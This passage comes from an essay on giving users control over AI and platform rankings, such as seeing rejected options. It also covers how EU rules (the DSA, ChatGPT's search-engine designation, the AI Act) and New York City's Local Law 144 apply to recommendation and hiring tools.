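| Asking for more options | Repeated requests can produce new names; hotel customers often stopped scrolling early | No known test |
| Seeing rejected options | A prototype gave recruiters a second table of candidates whose rank was uncertain | No known test |
| Choosing the ranking method | Schleef's experiment with lotteries | No known test |
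| Alerts about a slanted order | Epstein and colleagues' mock search engine | No known test |

Stating priorities first could give the model more information and give the nurse a standard for judging each hospital before a confident description influences her. The audits support only the first benefit, because they tested models without a person choosing. She might also commit to her priorities too early, for example by putting pay first and then learning from the list that one hospital offers training she had never considered. An assistant could allow for this by asking about her priorities again after she has seen the first hospitals.

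Shoppers rarely looked beyond the answer in Google's AI Mode, so few people may ask for more options. A button marked "five more" helps mainly those who already suspect that the list is incomplete. Telling the nurse that 55 other hospitals meet her requirements might make her suspect this, so it is worth testing the disclosure and the control together.

Showing what the assistant rejected can reveal mistakes that a longer list would not. Suppose the assistant tells the nurse that it left out one hospital because it is 45 minutes away and another because it has no day shifts. She might decide that five minutes over her limit don't matter. She might also know from a friend that the second hospital does have day shifts, and correct the assistant. A list of 55 rejected hospitals would be too long to read, so the assistant would do better to show the few that came closest to qualifying, with the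 reason it rejected each.

A trial could give each control to a random group of job seekers and leave another group with the plain list. The researchers would need to compare the groups' user agency, using the tests of learning, reach and priorities described earlier, because the number of button presses would be a poor measure of it.

### What European law requires of rankings

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some of these disclosures and controls. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main factors their recommendation systems use, why those factors matter and how users can change them. *DSA decoded # 10*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that platforms don't have to list every factor or publish exact weights. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says Article 27 overlaps with the ranking rules in a separate regulation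 on platforms and businesses.

A job board or property site that counts as a platform therefore has to tell the nurse roughly how it orders its listings. But terms and conditions are a poor place for this explanation, because she would have to find the passage, read it and connect it to the list in front of her, and she still wouldn't learn why one hospital came fifth.

Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option for each recommendation system "which is not based on profiling", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Broadly, with that option the service may use what the nurse types, such as a request for day shifts within forty minutes of home, but may not draw further conclusions about her from her personal data.

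An option to have the system ignore everything about a nurse except her request protects her privacy and stops the system from guessing what she wants. It may also concentrate choices, because two nurses who type the same request are more likely to get the same names. In the estimate for life decisions, overlap between people's lists mattered more than any other input in the table. The option would also not change the order of the list or any paid places.

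People may have the option but still find it hard to use. In *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), submitted to the Belgian regulator in March, the digital rights network EDRi alleges that YouTube breaches Article 38 and part of Article 27.

### How the rules apply to chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot to be given that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. The additional duties start in January 2027, so they do not yet apply as of December 2026.

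Because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, the duty to explain rankings in terms and conditions (Article 27) will not cover it, though the duty to offer an option without profiling will. A job board may therefore have to explain how it orders its listings, while the chatbot that recommends the job board does not. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a mixture of search engine and platform. It searches the web, but it also hosts custom versions that users build and share. If the Commission treated those hosting features as a platform, the case for applying Article 27 to them would be stronger.

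It is also unclear how far the rules apply when ChatGPT answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation doesn't seem to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions, and that the Commission may or may not bring the chat function under the rules separately. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that answers produced without a search should also count as search, since they meet the same need. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries, and it determines automatically when to search. The nurse could therefore ask for hospitals twice in one evening and get one list that the rules clearly cover and another that they may not.

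The most useful new duty may be to share data with researchers, which happens out of users' sight. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study serious risks to society, and others will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the company's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. Access to data could help researchers measure which options assistants leave out and how much different people's lists overlap, which no user can discover from her own list. Researchers would have to show that a study of job or university recommendations concerned a risk that the law recognises.

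### Rules for hiring tools

The EU's AI Act classes software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk, along with some systems that determine access to education, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. High-risk systems will have to meet requirements such as human oversight. The Commission's examples are tools that institutions use to assess people, so the category covers an assistant that ranks nurses for a hospital more clearly than one that helps a nurse decide where to apply.

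These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. The law firm adds that not every AI system used in employment counts as high-risk. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

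The record of New York City's older disclosure law for hiring tools shows how such a law can fail. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the United States.

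Few employers disclosed anything in the early days of New York City's Local Law 144, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and the city had no way to verify what they did disclose. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". City inspectors had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

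The inspectors had most trouble when an employer published nothing, because they couldn't tell a company that hid its ranking software from one that had none. As a result, applicants often didn't know that software was screening them, according to the Comptroller's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. When a law relies on employers to disclose their own software, inspectors need to be able to examine the hiring process directly.

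Enforcement in New York City may be getting stricter. The city agency responsible has more money and staff, and its new commissioner previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. Other states are also adding rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

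Even with full compliance, a rejected nurse would have little to act on. She would learn from the notice that software was involved, and from the audit how the tool treats groups of applicants. She would not learn whether she ranked eleventh or two-hundredth, whether the software misread her qualifications, or whether anyone at the hospital opened her application. If she knew that she had missed the list because the system had no record of her nursing licence, she could send a copy and ask the hospital to look again.
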